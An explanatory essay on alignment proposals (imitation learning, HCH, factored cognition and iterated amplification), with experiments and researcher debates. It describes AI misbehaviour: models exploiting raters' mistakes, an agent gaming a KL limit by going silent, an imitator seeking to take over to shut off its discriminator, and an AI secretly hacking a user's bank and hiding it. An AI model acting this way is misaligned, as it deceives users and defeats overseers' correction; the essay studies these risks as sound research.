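2. Find the weights for which the expert beats every policy so far by the widest margin.
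3. Stop if that margin is very small.
4. Otherwise, use reinforcement learning to find the best policy for those weights, add it to the list, and return to step 2.

Abbeel and Ng proved that this process stops after a limited number of rounds. A mix of the policies on the machine's list then performs nearly as well as the expert on the expert's true reward, though the machine may never identify that reward.

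Arbital's *Apprenticeship learning and mimicry* calls the match with Christiano's game "essentially perfect". The expert corresponds to Hugh, reinforcement learning to Arthur, and step 2 to Eva, because finding those weights is the same problem as training a classifier to separate the expert from the earlier policies. Eva has to train against all the earlier policies because she and Arthur could otherwise cycle, each responding only to the other's last move.

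But Abbeel and Ng assumed in their main analysis that reinforcement learning finds the best policy for any weights, which guarantees that Arthur can match the expert. Christiano considered what happens when Arthur can't, using the example of a video game in which the human player sometimes collects a star and Arthur cannot learn to. Eva may settle on the rule that anyone who collects a star is human. Arthur then trains to collect stars, fails, and may end up with very few points, even if he could have scored as highly as the human in other ways.

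In Christiano's version, the human looks at Eva's rule, perhaps simply by reading the weights, and stops collecting stars. Eva then has to find another difference, and the human adapts again while still trying to score well. This gets difficult when the two players move through the game in different ways. The human could then make the choices by giving instructions such as "move to point X" to a machine-controlled character, so that the path looks like a machine's.

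Christiano suspected that researchers already did this informally when they chose tasks and demonstrations that their systems could copy. He also argued that imitation can go beyond human level, contrary to a common objection, because the demonstrator can have AI help. He thought the main problem was that learning to imitate is often harder than reaching the same goal in another way. Researchers were already working on that problem, and he didn't expect it to become radically harder as AI improved.

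### Cohen's reply

In 2019 Michael Cohen asked whether people could run many imitated humans at high speed to prevent anyone from building dangerous AI. His post *Just Imitate Humans?* proposes putting a group of people in a house with a computer, showing them text, pictures and videos, and recording what they type. A model learns to predict the typing, and Cohen thought that with enough data it would be safe to run. In the discussion, Wei Dai sent him a list of earlier writing on imitation, including Christiano's posts.

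Cohen did not see why a good approximation of ideal sequence prediction would fall short. He conceded that an imitator with too little data or a poor method might fail as the block-stacking robot does, but said it would learn to do everything a human can do that it is able to learn. He thought that wanting it to solve the task in some better way was just wishing for a safe and more capable AI. He thought meeting halfway might combine the worst of approval and imitation. He also worried that Arthur would have an incentive to take over the world to shut Eva off, but then withdrew this concern for existing adversarial networks, whose generators don't treat the discriminator as part of the world.

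Cohen's setting avoids the physical side of the block problem, because a computer can output any key a person can press. The problem can still arise if the model is too small, has seen too few examples, or gets stuck in training. Cohen's reassurance about what the imitator will learn doesn't remove it, because Christiano's robot also learns as much of the person's behavior as it can, and the only part it can learn is how to fail.

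Dai's main objection was that an imitation accurate enough to be safe is a much smaller target than human-level AI in general, and needs more specific and expensive data. A goal-directed AI needs to model people only in as much detail as its goal requires, but an imitator has to copy all sorts of quirks and biases, because nobody knows which parts of a mind are safe to leave out. Dai therefore expected dangerous goal-directed AI to arrive before safe imitations could stop it.

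Cohen answered that an AI capable of taking over the world would also have to model people's strategic thinking, along with much of the rest of the world, while an imitator has to model only one household in the situations it will meet. He accepted that reinforcement learning needs far less data than imitation for chess, and somewhat less for driving. He also thought a moderately inaccurate copy would be safe enough, because modeling the person as indifferent to human life would be a very extreme error.

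Dai was also concerned that people, and therefore imitations of people, may not be safe in extreme or unusual circumstances. Imitations at work could easily face such circumstances. For example, they might manage other imitations and realise that they were imitations themselves, which has never happened to anyone in the training data. Cohen judged such cases by asking what the real people would do if called in to choose the next action. He didn't think well-adjusted people would end up killing everyone, however strange things became.

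An imitation can face unusual conditions even when the work is ordinary. In a version that Cohen described in the discussion, the system calls in the real people whenever it expects to learn a lot from their answer. If the job is to write a program, these people haven't seen most of the work, so they have to review the recent actions and any notes before they continue. Dai pointed out that a perfect imitator of them would behave like a programmer who loses all memory between steps and has to rely on notes. Cohen agreed, but added that one step could be a large piece of the program. Dai was sceptical of the whole plan, though no more than of other safety proposals, and thought it might deserve a place among several approaches.

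In *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (2021), Cohen, Marcus Hutter and Neel Nanda developed the idea of asking for help. Their imitator keeps a set of plausible models of the person. It gives each action the lowest probability that any of these models gives it, and uses the probability left over to ask the person. Suppose three models give "pay the invoice" probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7, and give the remaining probability to "query it". The imitator pays with probability 0.7, queries with probability 0.1, and asks for help with probability 0.2. If an event would have been unlikely with the person in charge, the method limits its probability with the imitator in charge. This holds even in a world that never resets, where one mistake can change everything that follows.

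The chance that the system asks a question falls to zero over time, because the sum of its cubes over all steps is finite. The system may still ask many questions, since the chance could fall as slowly as t^(−0.4), which is about one question in 250 steps after a million steps. The guarantee also requires the true description of the person to be among the models the system considers, which is not the case if the system is too limited to represent the person. Cohen has kept his general view, and he and Hutter still defended imitation in 2025.

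### Copying someone better than the model

In a later online discussion, Christiano explained that *Against mimicry* was mostly motivated by the case of imitating an amplified agent, a person who can call on many copies of the current AI. This makes his argument considerably stronger. Larger models and more data can close the gap between a model and an ordinary person, but an amplified agent improves whenever the model does, so at some point the model lacks the capacity to copy it.

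Christiano expected to train on ratings instead, which rewards the model for exploiting the rater's mistakes. He mentioned two possible remedies that he called tricky but maybe helpful. One was "meeting halfway", and the other was to let the model search for high ratings but limit its KL divergence from an attempted imitation.

Cohen, Bengio, Hutter and Stuart Russell examined the second remedy in *RL, but don’t do anything I wouldn’t do*, with discouraging results. An imitator can score well on D(P ‖ Q) while giving some probability to an action the person never takes. An agent that copies this imitator exactly has zero divergence from the imitator but infinite divergence from the person.

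The main theorem shows how an agent could use this slack. In a situation that has never come up before, an ideal predictor can't rule out that the person will switch to some new and simple behaviour. Because the predictor weights programs by length, a switch that takes 20 extra bits to describe gets at least about a millionth of the original program's weight. The agent can therefore wait for such a situation and switch to maximising its reward, for a one-time penalty of at most about 14 nats, even if the person would never behave that way. More training data helps only by making simple, unprecedented events rarer, which happens extremely slowly.

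Real language models are not ideal predictors, so Cohen and colleagues ran a small experiment. The language model Mixtral served as both teacher and student, and reinforcement learning rewarded the teacher when the student's replies sounded positive. They limited the teacher's total divergence from the original model to 10 or 20 nats per conversation. With 20 nats, the teacher learned to send empty messages. The student then sent empty replies, which counted as neutral and earned half the maximum reward. Most of the divergence came at the start, and staying silent added little after that. With 10 nats, the teacher stayed silent only some of the time. Another language model rated the original teacher above the 20-nat version in 89% of comparisons.

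A budget of 10 nats corresponds roughly to behaviour seen once in 22,000 conversations, and the researchers doubted that real teachers stonewall students even that often. The experiment is weak evidence about powerful agents, because the only harm was rudeness and there were only a few training runs. But it shows a model finding a simple behaviour that real people almost never show, even though the imitator assigns it some probability.

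Cohen and colleagues propose setting the limit relative to the cautious imitator that asks for help. If its set of models includes the true model of the person, this imitator never gives an action a higher probability than the person does, so an agent that stays close to it is at least as close to the person. Nobody yet knows how to build a practical version. The proposal would also bring back the copycat's original problem, because a limit strict enough to forbid everything the person never does would forbid the slow stack too.

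## HCH: a person who consults perfect imitations of the same person

For Christiano's purposes, the hardest person to imitate was one who could consult many copies of the current AI. In January 2016 he described the ideal form of this arrangement, in which every copy is a perfect imitation of the same person. *Humans Consulting HCH* (Christiano 2018), a reprint of the original post, starts with Hugh, who has a machine that answers questions exactly as he would if he had the machine too. Hugh can therefore consult a copy of himself, who can consult another copy, and so on without end. Christiano called this HCH, short for "Humans Consulting HCH", after Yudkowsky suggested a name that contains itself.

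Write H(q, f) for Hugh's answer to question q when he can consult a machine f. HCH is then a machine that satisfies

HCH(q) = H(q, HCH) for every question q.

Hugh might answer the same question differently on different days, so strictly speaking, both sides are probability distributions over answers. As Rafael Harth pointed out in the comments on the post, someone also has to choose who the person is and how long each copy gets to think. Nobody could build HCH, because it needs unlimited copies, and time has to stop for each copy while it waits for answers.

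Christiano considered HCH the best precise description he had of a person's "enlightened judgment", though he said it had plenty of problems. The 2012 proposal defined that judgment using one hypothetical person who thinks for centuries and might go mad. In HCH each copy can stop after an hour or a day, which is much closer to the conditions in which anybody could record a real person's behaviour. The drawback is that many short sittings have to achieve what one long one would.

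### One question through three levels

The research organisation Ought, which spent several years exploring this idea, uses a multiplication as its example in Ought's *A taxonomy of approaches to capability amplification*. Here is one way it could go:

1. The top copy receives "What is 351 × 5019?" He asks one copy for 300 × 5019 and another for 51 × 5019.
2. The copy with 300 × 5019 asks for 3 × 5019 and plans to add two zeros. The copy with 51 × 5019 asks for 50 × 5019 and plans to add 5,019.
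3. The two copies at the third level find these easy enough to do alone. They reply 15,057 and 250,950.

The second-level copies then report 1,505,700 and 255,969. The top copy adds them to get 1,761,669, but the copy who calculated 3 × 5019 never learns what that product was used for.

The same pattern can apply when nobody knows the method in advance. A commenter on Christiano's post imagined Hugh trying to prove a mathematical conjecture. Hugh can't prove it, but he can see that it would follow from three smaller results, so he asks a copy of himself to prove each one. A copy who can't prove his result splits it again, until someone receives a piece he can prove. Different branches might prove the same small result thousands of times, so Ought suggests saving answers for reuse.

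In weak HCH, a copy can only ask another copy a question and get an answer. In strong HCH, a copy can also send follow-up messages to a copy it has already consulted, and pass along pointers, which are labels that stand for a document or another copy without showing its contents. For example, no copy would have time to read a list of a million names, but with pointers, a copy asked to sort the list can hand half of it to another copy without reading it. Christiano later used "HCH" for the strong version, but many other writers still use it for the weak one.

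Ought notes that pointers let the system run any computer program, since each copy could carry out a single mechanical step. But if the copies are running a program that none of them understands, the answer no longer depends on Hugh's judgment, which was the reason for using him.

### Versions that someone could build

Christiano defined three variants that use real machinery in place of perfect copies:

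- HCHᴾ uses a prediction algorithm P. Its answer is P's prediction of what a person would say after consulting HCHᴾ.
- max-HCHᴬ uses a reinforcement learning algorithm A. Its answer is whatever A outputs when it tries to get the highest evaluation from a person who has consulted max-HCHᴬ.
- HCHᵐᵃʳᵏᵉᵗ uses a prediction market, in which traders bet on what will happen. Its answer is the market's prediction of what a person will say after consulting HCHᵐᵃʳᵏᵉᵗ.

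HCHᴾ differs from "P's prediction of HCH", in which P predicts what the ideal, unlimited tree of copies would conclude. Nobody can observe that tree, so nobody can check the prediction or train P on the right answer. In HCHᴾ, P predicts a real person, Hugh, who has the real, imperfect system in front of him. Developers can put Hugh in that position and use what he says as training data. In Harth's construction, P first learns to predict Hugh working alone, then Hugh with the help of that first predictor, then Hugh with the help of the second, and so on. Iterated amplification is a practical way to train towards the same end.

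Christiano expected HCHᴾ to make worse predictions than P could make of HCH directly. Suppose P has learned patterns that predict which molecules will bind to a protein, but Hugh could not describe those patterns. If the developers ask P what HCH would conclude about a molecule, P may predict that so much deliberation would reach the truth, and so output its own best guess. HCHᴾ can only output what Hugh would say after asking about smaller parts of the problem. If he doesn't know which parts to ask about, HCHᴾ's answer won't make use of the patterns P learned.

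None of the three variants can be more capable than the predictor, learner or traders inside it. Christiano said he didn't know whether they would be equally capable. He guessed that max-HCH could probably match its learner, and that HCHᴾ and the market version probably could not match the predictor and traders inside them. This is a serious weakness in the pure prediction version, because developers who used HCHᴾ instead of using P directly would probably get a less capable system.

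The learner in max-HCH has an advantage because Hugh only has to recognise a good answer, which is often easier than producing one. But max-HCH searches for outputs that score highly, so it could find some that merely fool Hugh. Arbital's *Humans consulting HCH*, another version of the post, considers maximising the score that HCH itself would give. Christiano thought this was much more likely to lead to good actions, but nobody can obtain HCH's scores to train on.

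He also saw a tension between ability and faithfulness to the person's considered judgment, both of which he wanted from any of these systems. If Hugh refuses to act on answers he can't follow, the system is safer but less capable. Christiano left open whether a prudent person could achieve both.

### Questions that never end

Richard Kennaway asked in the comments how the process ever stops. If Hugh answers a question by asking the machine, the imitated Hugh does the same, and the question passes down an endless line of imitations who do no work. Another commenter replied that Hugh can answer what he can and split up the rest. He can also send along a record of how the question arose, so that a copy can notice a loop in which A depends on B, B on C, and C on A. Kennaway restated this as a rule that Hugh may only ask questions smaller, in some well-defined sense, than the one he was asked.

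Ought's solution gives the top copy of Hugh a budget, say 1,000 calls to a person, so it doesn't rely on Hugh to judge the size of a question. He gives part of the budget to each question he asks and gets back whatever the other copies don't use. A copy with no budget left has to answer alone, so the tree is always finite. A copy who runs out too early can say that he made no progress.

Endless chains also mean that the definition can fail to pick out a single machine. If Hugh passes on every question and repeats the reply, then H(q, f) is the same as f(q), and every possible machine satisfies the equation. The commenter cousin_it described another case, in which a "universal answer" brainwashes anyone who reads it into giving that same answer to whatever he was asked. A machine that always gives the universal answer would also satisfy the equation, since any Hugh who consults it will repeat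 it.

Christiano conceded that when chains of questions don't have to end, there is a whole class of solutions, even after someone has specified exactly how Hugh behaves. He thought the designers would have to work to rule out any bad ones, and he wouldn't count on a training method to find the good one by luck.

A finite tree has only one solution, because the copies at the bottom consult nobody and every other answer follows from theirs. The universal answer therefore can't arise just because every copy receives it from the copies below. But one copy could still write it by mistake or on a bad day, and everyone above him might then pass it on.

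### A billion copies

cousin_it also asked what HCH could do with limited resources. Each person has a day to think and can make ten queries to the level below, and there are ten levels. Christiano guessed that this was in the ballpark of going from no calculus to general relativity, at least with pointers. He added that it was hard to know, and that most people were less optimistic.

The number of copies is 1 + 10 + 100 + … + 10⁹, or about 1.1 billion, and together they work for about three million years. Far fewer mathematicians and physicists developed general relativity over a few centuries, but each of them spent years learning the subject. cousin_it replied that one day isn't enough even to become fluent in calculus. He asked Christiano to describe what people at each level would do all day, and Christiano did not answer in that discussion. Yudkowsky had posed a similar challenge, about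 copies who start with little knowledge of mathematics and each stop after one day. He ruled out having them mechanically run an AI program, since that would bypass the people.

So many copies also make many mistakes. If each has an independent one-in-a-billion chance of making an error, the chance that none of them does is

(1 − 10⁻⁹)^1,111,111,111 ≈ e^(−1.11) ≈ 33%.

No real person is nearly that reliable. Christiano imagined that on one day in a million he might feel an irresistible urge to watch the world burn. In a tree of this size, about 1,100 of the copies would feel that urge.

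Most errors do little harm. Nine copies in ten are at the bottom of the tree, where each handles a tiny part of the task. A false proof of a small result may fail when the copy above tries to use it, and some answers concern approaches that a copy later abandons. In the multiplication example, if the copy who multiplies by 300 forgets a zero, the total comes to 406,539, and the top copy can see that this is far from 350 × 5,000. But if a third-level copy answers 15,047, which is ten too low, the total is wrong by 1,000 and looks reasonable. Ought points out that an error by the top copy goes straight into the answer.

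John Wentworth thinks HCH would select for the worst kind of error, the kind that persuades people. In his scenario, a copy far down the tree ignores his task and replies that the person at the top urgently needs to know something, and he includes an argument for it. The people above him choose which messages to pass on, and they favour the most compelling ones, whether or not they are true.

Suppose one in a million of the bottom copies writes such a message, which makes 1,000 messages. Each has to get past nine people to reach the final answer. If each person passes it on with a 10% chance, the expected number that get through is one millionth. If the chance is 90%, it is 387. The result depends far more on how persuasive the best messages can be than on how rare such messages are at the bottom, and a large tree produces many candidates. Wentworth's argument does not require any copy to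 have bad intentions.

Voting helps against accidental errors. Three copies can take each step independently, with a majority vote deciding whether to accept it. If each copy errs once in a million steps, two of the three will be wrong on the same step about three times in a trillion. This triples the work but lowers the chance of any bad decision in the tree to about 0.3%. Christiano called this kind of improvement reliability amplification.

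Perfect imitations of one person share all his blind spots. If Hugh answers a question wrongly 60% of the time, a majority vote of three copies is wrong 65% of the time, so voting slightly raises the error rate. This is why Christiano treated "bad" inputs, on which a person is likely to fail, as a separate problem.

### Small pieces and strange inputs

Each copy gets so little time partly because developers can record thousands of people working for ten minutes but can't collect many samples of somebody working for ten years. Another reason is security. In October 2016 Christiano considered a person who fails whenever he sees a certain phrase, without knowing that it affects him. If the system splits each message into small parts and keeps most of them behind pointers, no copy has to read the whole message. An attacker then has to trick the copies into putting the phrase together. Christiano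 hoped that repeating this would make bad inputs steadily harder to find. He later added that this technique, which he called meta-execution, clearly couldn't work on its own.

Wei Dai, who had questioned Cohen's plan to imitate people, argued that splitting a task into small pieces loses too much of what a person knows. An experienced translator knows far more than she can explain, and she uses that knowledge when she reads whole sentences in context. If she sees one word at a time, she can't use most of it. Dai thought that understanding a request and being helpful also depend on this kind of knowledge. Copies who see only fragments would interpret them too literally and miss a sentence's second meaning.

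The system could make up for this by learning about language and helpfulness from outside sources, including people. Dai replied that this only moves the problem. Learning from people in large pieces may expose them to something that corrupts their judgment, while learning in small pieces won't give the system the information it needs. He could not see how a system would learn corrigibility safely. Christiano agreed that splitting tasks would lose some abilities, and he was willing to start with an "impoverished overseer" who could respond only to the billion most common queries.

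They disagreed partly about which failures matter. In Dai's example, a user asks for help making money, and the AI secretly hacks into his bank because it doesn't know he would object. Christiano called this a failure of competence that a reasonably able system could avoid. Hiding the break-in so that the user couldn't correct it would be a failure of corrigibility. A system that never does this might still be clumsy, but the user could keep improving it.

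A small change in how a copy words a question can affect whether the result is corrigible. Suppose a copy has to decide what to do for a user, and first asks another copy what the user values. If the first copy then asks which behaviour is best according to those values, Christiano thought the result would never be reliably corrigible, because the answer might be to stop the user interfering. Christiano recommended asking instead what to do given a best guess about what the user values. The user's opinion then still counts, and checking with the user can be the right action. Christiano admitted that he did not know exactly what a person in the tree should do to remain corrigible, and that a giant organisation made of aligned agents could be unaligned.

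Dai's earlier concern about how people behave in unusual circumstances applies whatever the size of the pieces. Suppose a player discovers that a computer game has accidentally evolved creatures that seem conscious. May he turn it off? Does it matter if he saves the game first but never plans to resume it, or if identical creatures exist in other copies? Human moral instincts developed in a narrow range of situations, and Dai saw no reason to trust them here. Keeping the game running is not necessarily the cautious choice either, because the computer could be doing something more valuable. He thought AI designers should treat people as components with safety problems of their own.

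William Saunders, a researcher at Ought, thought that some of the confidence in HCH came from a mistaken picture of it, in which each copy is like someone hired online for a few minutes of work. This worker means well, thinks like a human and writes in plain language, so the whole system should stay within normal human reasoning. Saunders found it hard to trust such a system as it grew, because the workers might hand control to an unsafe process without realising it.

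He suggested imagining that a team of safety researchers lists 100 million possible questions in a table and works out in advance how to split each one. HCH would then amount to looking up questions in the table. Since the table would be too large to write, the team could instead write a manual, train a person to apply it, and test that person's performance. Most of the safety would come from the team's preparation rather than the person's good nature.

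Dai answered that this gives up part of what made the approach attractive. The hope had been to use human judgment as it is, without first having to find and solve every important problem of reasoning. Saunders partly agreed, but said that a trained person could still catch things a table would miss, such as a typing error in a question. This helps less when the pieces are smaller, because each person then sees less that could reveal an error.

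### What happened when people tried it

Ought tested the part of HCH that real people can try. Its *Factored Cognition* defines the term as breaking difficult thinking into many small tasks for people who don't know the whole problem. It asks readers to imagine having 15 minutes and 100 fast copies of themselves, each also with 15 minutes. If each copy has 100 assistants of its own, 10,101 people work on the question for a total of about 2,500 hours.

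The first experiment was a relay. Buck Shlegeris proposed it, and Ben Goldhaber and Owain Evans describe it in *Solving Math Problems by Relay*. Between September and November 2018, 103 programmers volunteered to work on puzzles from Project Euler, a website of math problems that require programming. Each player had ten minutes, then passed the code and a page of notes to someone who had seen none of it. A player working alone would have needed 20 to 90 minutes per puzzle.

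The players started 40 puzzles and solved four, after 48 hours of work in total. The longest chain had 41 players and failed, probably because of a one-line bug that nobody found in ten minutes. One participant recalled opening ten pages of notes with no clear next step and spending the whole turn reading. Turns went better when the previous player had left a self-contained task, such as writing a fast test for prime numbers.

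Goldhaber and Evans concluded only that a relay of inexperienced players is probably less efficient than the usual way of working. They did not run a proper comparison, and most players worked on only a few puzzles. Work in a relay also passes from one player to the next, rather than branching into a tree as it does in HCH. The players were strangers with different habits, whereas copies of one person could agree on a way of taking notes once and use it everywhere.

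The second experiment was about checking arguments. Ought (2020) had an expert read a film review by Roger Ebert and write a claim about it that was either very likely true or very likely false. The expert then supported the claim with smaller claims and short quotations, and another expert added quotations against it. Judges who had not read the review each saw one step of the argument and estimated how likely that step was to hold. The claim was accepted only if every step passed.

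The researchers collected 2,722 judgments and analysed 49 arguments, 24 of them for true claims. They combined several judgments of each step and chose the cut-offs afterwards, to accept as many true claims as possible while keeping more than 80% of the accepted claims true:

| What the judges saw | Accepted claims that were true | True claims accepted | Correct overall |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| The claim alone | 100% | 8% | 55% |
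| The claim with quotations | 82% | 36% | 65% |
| Smaller claims, each with quotations | 91% | 42% | 69% |

Rejecting every claim would have been right about half the time, so the method distinguished some good arguments from bad ones. But the size of the improvement depended on the cut-offs, and other reasonable choices lowered the accuracy in the last row to 59% or 55%. Judges also disagreed widely about the same step, and Ought could not tell whether the two kinds of argument really differed in accuracy.

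The mistakes show what people miss when they see only part of a text. One false claim said that a film was about high-school activists. The quotations described the characters as rich "kids" and "brats", which seemed to fit. The whole review made it clear that they were young adults, because one had graduated from college, but this evidence was too spread out for the opposing expert to fit into a short quotation. With one choice of cut-offs, the method wrongly accepted nine claims, and in eight cases the judges failed to notice that key evidence was missing. The most common reason for rejecting a true claim was that the review supported it only indirectly. For example, two paragraphs may make it obvious that the critic liked a film even though no sentence states it.

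This experiment was easier than HCH in one respect, because an expert who had read everything decided how to split the argument, while the copies in HCH have to find the split themselves. On the other hand, the arguments were at most two levels deep. Ought hoped that five levels would be much more reliable, but this experiment did not test that.

Wentworth considers the question more or less settled against HCH. In a post that he described as deliberately one-sided, he called HCH an infinite bureaucracy and cited ordinary companies as evidence that people split up problems badly. He argued that a business owner who knows no law and a lawyer who doesn't know the business will usually write a worse contract than an owner who knows both, even though people have had centuries and plenty of money to solve this problem. An engineer in the discussion agreed, saying that ten people can design a better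 product than one but have to keep explaining things to each other, because fixing a problem with a laser may require a different algorithm.

Dai was also sceptical of HCH, but he thought the comparison was unfair. Economists mostly explain the inefficiency of organisations by their members' conflicting interests, and copies of one person who share a task have few such conflicts. Wentworth replied that people with the same aims still have trouble finding out what matters to everyone else. Another participant gave the example of his housemates during the pandemic, who trusted each other completely but spent hours every week negotiating about risks until they set a price on each small chance of infection.

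Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, had predicted before anybody played the relay that it would be very slow on hard problems. He thought HCH would differ because its designers could develop one elaborate set of working methods and give it to every copy without extra work. Wentworth accepted this argument, but said that proposals should then focus on those methods and test them on people. That seems right, because the relay and the film reviews show that untrained strangers split problems badly, but neither is much evidence of what a well-trained person could do with copies who had the same training.

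Language models make such tests easier, because one model can play every part and the copies are identical. EleutherAI, an open research group, had GPT-3 do arithmetic by splitting it into smaller steps, which let the model complete toy tasks it couldn't otherwise do. The result supports the basic idea that several limited copies can do more than one copy alone. But arithmetic is a favourable case, because schoolchildren learn how to split up a long multiplication, and later models can do many such sums unaided. Wentworth had made a similar complaint about two papers with encouraging results, which used tasks that were easy to divide and programmed the divisions in advance. By 2022 Ought had published a software library and a tutorial for building programs out of many calls to a language model, which let other researchers try harder tasks.

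## Iterated amplification: training on the judgments of a human helped by the model

HCH answers questions with an endless tree of perfect copies of one person, which nobody can build. Iterated amplification is Christiano's method for training a single fast model to give roughly the answers that such a tree would give. It works as a loop:

1. Train a model to answer easy questions the way Hugh, the overseer, answers them alone.
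2. Amplify the model by letting Hugh answer harder questions with many calls to it.
3. Distil the team by training a new model to give the team's answers directly, without Hugh.
4. Go back to step 2 with the new model.

If Xₙ is the model after n rounds and H is Hugh, then

Xₙ₊₁ = Distil(Amplify(H, Xₙ)).

Suppose Hugh makes ten calls to the model for each question and distillation loses nothing. The starting model does the work of one person, the model after one round does the work of 11, and the model after two rounds does the work of 111. After nine rounds it does the work of 1.1 billion people, the size of the tree that cousin_it asked about, although Hugh has only ever split up one question at a time. Distilling that much work into a real model loses some of it, and much of the debate about the method is about what gets lost.

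Christiano compared the loop to AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned Go by playing against itself. Its neural network suggests moves, a search that uses the network finds better ones (amplification), and the network then learns to suggest those moves immediately (distillation). Unlike Go, where the rules determine who won, iterated amplification has no standard for a good answer except the way Hugh divides questions and combines the replies.

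### From ALBA to the first experiment

Christiano published an early version of the scheme in 2016 under the name ALBA. His code repository, *alba*, describes it as a candidate scheme for training an aligned reinforcement learner. The code ran with mocked-up AI capabilities because its purpose was to state exactly how the system would work. Christiano warned that the design still had a number of "deal-breaking problems". *Iterated Amplification*, a later collection of his posts, presents the method as an outline with three parts: turning the overseer's judgment into a reward, amplifying the model, and making it robust. Researchers can use any algorithm for each part.

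The method is meant for tasks that neither a person nor a program can score, such as designing a transit system. Developers could train on something easier to measure, such as user satisfaction, but a system that maximises satisfaction ratings may learn to manipulate users. OpenAI's *Learning complex goals with iterated amplification* (2018) gives the example of defending a computer network. A person who can't judge the whole defence can still split the problem into attacks on the servers, attacks on the routers, and how the two might interact. The person can also do very small pieces of the job, such as deciding whether one line in a log file looks suspicious, and the method needs both abilities.

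In *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018) ran the loop on five puzzles. They chose puzzles with known answers so that they could check the results, but the loop never used those answers. In place of Hugh, they used a hand-written script that could split each question and look up single facts.

| Task | What the model sees | Question | Calls to the script |
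|---|---|---|---:|
| Permutation powering | A rule for shuffling 64 items | Where is an item after up to 63 shuffles? | 7,000 |
| Sequential assignments | 64 variables, each defined as a number or from two others | What is the value of one variable? | 6,000 |
| Wildcard search | A value of −1, 0 or 1 for every six-digit binary string | What is the total for all strings that fit a pattern? | 10,000 |
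| Shortest path | 64 points and 128 one-way links | How far is one point from another? | 24,000 |
| Union find | 64 points in separate trees, with one labelled point in each | What is the label in this point's tree? | 20,000 |

To find where an item is after 13 shuffles, the script queries the model for the item's position after 6, queries it again for where an item in that position goes after another 6, and looks up the effect of the last shuffle. For 2 or 3 shuffles, the script needs only lookups, so it could answer these questions even while the model's outputs were still random. The model learned to reproduce those answers, so the script could use it to answer questions about 4 to 7 shuffles, then 8 to 15, and so on up to 63.

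Four processes ran at the same time:

1. The script answered some questions with the model's help, and the researchers recorded each step.
2. A second model, the human-predictor, learned from these records to predict which smaller questions the script would ask and what final answer it would give.
3. The human-predictor took the script's place and produced many more answers with the main model's help.
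4. The main model learned to give those answers directly.

The human-predictor applies counterfactual oversight on a small scale, because its predictions replace most of the overseer's work while the real overseer keeps supplying fresh examples. The predictor has to keep learning because the replies Hugh would react to change as the main model improves.

Both models were Transformers, the type of neural network used in most language models. The main model had a six-layer part that processed all the facts of a puzzle and a three-layer part that answered many questions about them. Reusing the first part's output for every question made training about ten times faster. The human-predictor received only the questions and replies, not the whole puzzle. The researchers began with puzzles of size 8 and increased the size, up to 64, whenever the main model matched at least 85% of its training answers.

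Christiano and colleagues compared amplification with ordinary supervised training on the correct answers. The amplified models solved all five tasks, with at worst a modest slowdown. They needed about twice as much computation per question, because the system had to generate its own training answers. But they needed far less outside help, using between 6,000 and 24,000 calls to the script, whereas supervised training used tens of millions of correct examples. Christiano and colleagues expected realistic tasks to need many more calls, but thought that learning to split a task would usually still take less of this help than learning to solve it.

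The experiment shows that the loop can be stable. This wasn't obvious beforehand, because the training target changes as the model does and nothing outside the loop corrects it. But the script always split questions correctly, so the results don't show whether people can split up real problems, or whether a model could learn to imitate them when they do. The researchers also started with a set of questions that covered every smaller question the script would ask, and designers would have to build such a set for a real task. The tests measured average fidelity, meaning accuracy on typical puzzles. A script for shuffling numbers has no values for the model to distort and can't be manipulated, so the experiment tested whether the method could learn but not whether it was safe.

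Christiano and colleagues gave some reasons to expect the method to work for people. A team of ten copies doesn't have to be efficient, because the next model can learn from it even if it does only 10% better than one copy. The copies can also work one after another, and they have no competing interests, as Dai pointed out in reply to Wentworth. But a small gain leaves little room for losses in distillation. If ability were a single number, a 10% gain followed by a 5% loss would leave a net gain of 4.5% per round, which adds up over many rounds, but a 10% loss would leave the model slightly worse each time.

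### Imitating the team or earning its approval

The model in the experiment learned by imitation. Christiano and colleagues suspected that in many important applications, developers would instead learn a reward function from the team's judgments and train the model to maximise it. Christiano usually had this kind of distillation in mind. It is a limited form of reinforcement learning, because each answer is scored separately and training does not reward the model for accepting a lower score on one answer to get a higher score on a later one.

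One reason for his preference was the block-stacking problem, since the team is by design more capable than the model that has to copy it. He also thought exact imitation was a poor method when the range of possible outputs is very large. Finally, he thought an AI system would have to be able to search through many possible actions for the one with the highest predicted score, because this is a good algorithm and the system would need it to keep up with its rivals. Banning such searches during training would therefore only postpone the problem.

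The change gives up the best safety argument for imitation. Suppose the team has to recommend a transit plan. On its own, it would propose a sound plan that it rates 0.6. It would give 0.8 to a brilliant plan that it would never think of, and 0.9 to a disastrous plan with a very persuasive justification. A perfect imitator proposes the sound plan. A model that maximises the rating proposes the disastrous plan if it can find it. If it can't, it may find the brilliant one, and the chance of finding such plans is the reason to use ratings.

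Hubinger (2020), in *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI*, compared the two kinds of distillation by asking what each would produce with unlimited data, model size and training time. Imitative amplification leads to HCH, a tree made entirely of people. Its safety depends on who these people are and how they work, which the designers can partly control. Approval-based amplification leads to a tree in which people alternate with models, each trained to win the approval of a person who consults an earlier model. Showing that this tree is safe would require analysing all of those models, any of which might be gaming the approval signal. Hubinger thought its safety would be quite difficult to guarantee.

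He mentions that Hugh could get HCH back by writing down his own answer before he sees the model's, then basing his score on how close the two are. This turns approval back into imitation, but it also removes the reward for the brilliant plan.

Hubinger separates the resources needed to train a system from how useful the system is once trained. Training on approval may take fewer resources, and the trained system may be more useful, for the same reason that gave max-HCH its advantage. The system may also offer ideas that only sound good. Developers will notice if these fail quickly, but if the failures take years to appear, approval-based training will look better than it is. Imitation has a competitive weakness too, because even a perfect imitation of HCH can't solve problems that need sudden insight and that people can't split up.

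He also warns that neither method guarantees what objective the trained model pursues. A model might learn to answer well only because this serves some other objective. Hubinger hoped to check for a simpler property that would rule this out, which he calls myopia. A myopic model chooses each answer by a fixed standard, such as closeness to HCH, and ignores the answer's consequences. Without myopia, even an imitator could go wrong in a small way, by giving simple and less useful answers because they make Hugh's next step easier to predict. Training on approval is compatible with myopia, but it directly rewards the model for fooling Hugh, so it may produce models that hide more from him.

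### Losses over many rounds

Each model learns from a team that includes the previous model, so losses accumulate. If each round keeps 99% of what matters in Hugh's judgment, about 90% remains after ten rounds, 61% after fifty and 37% after a hundred. Nobody can measure "what matters" this precisely, but the calculation shows why a copy that is good enough to use once may still be too inaccurate to start a long series of later models.

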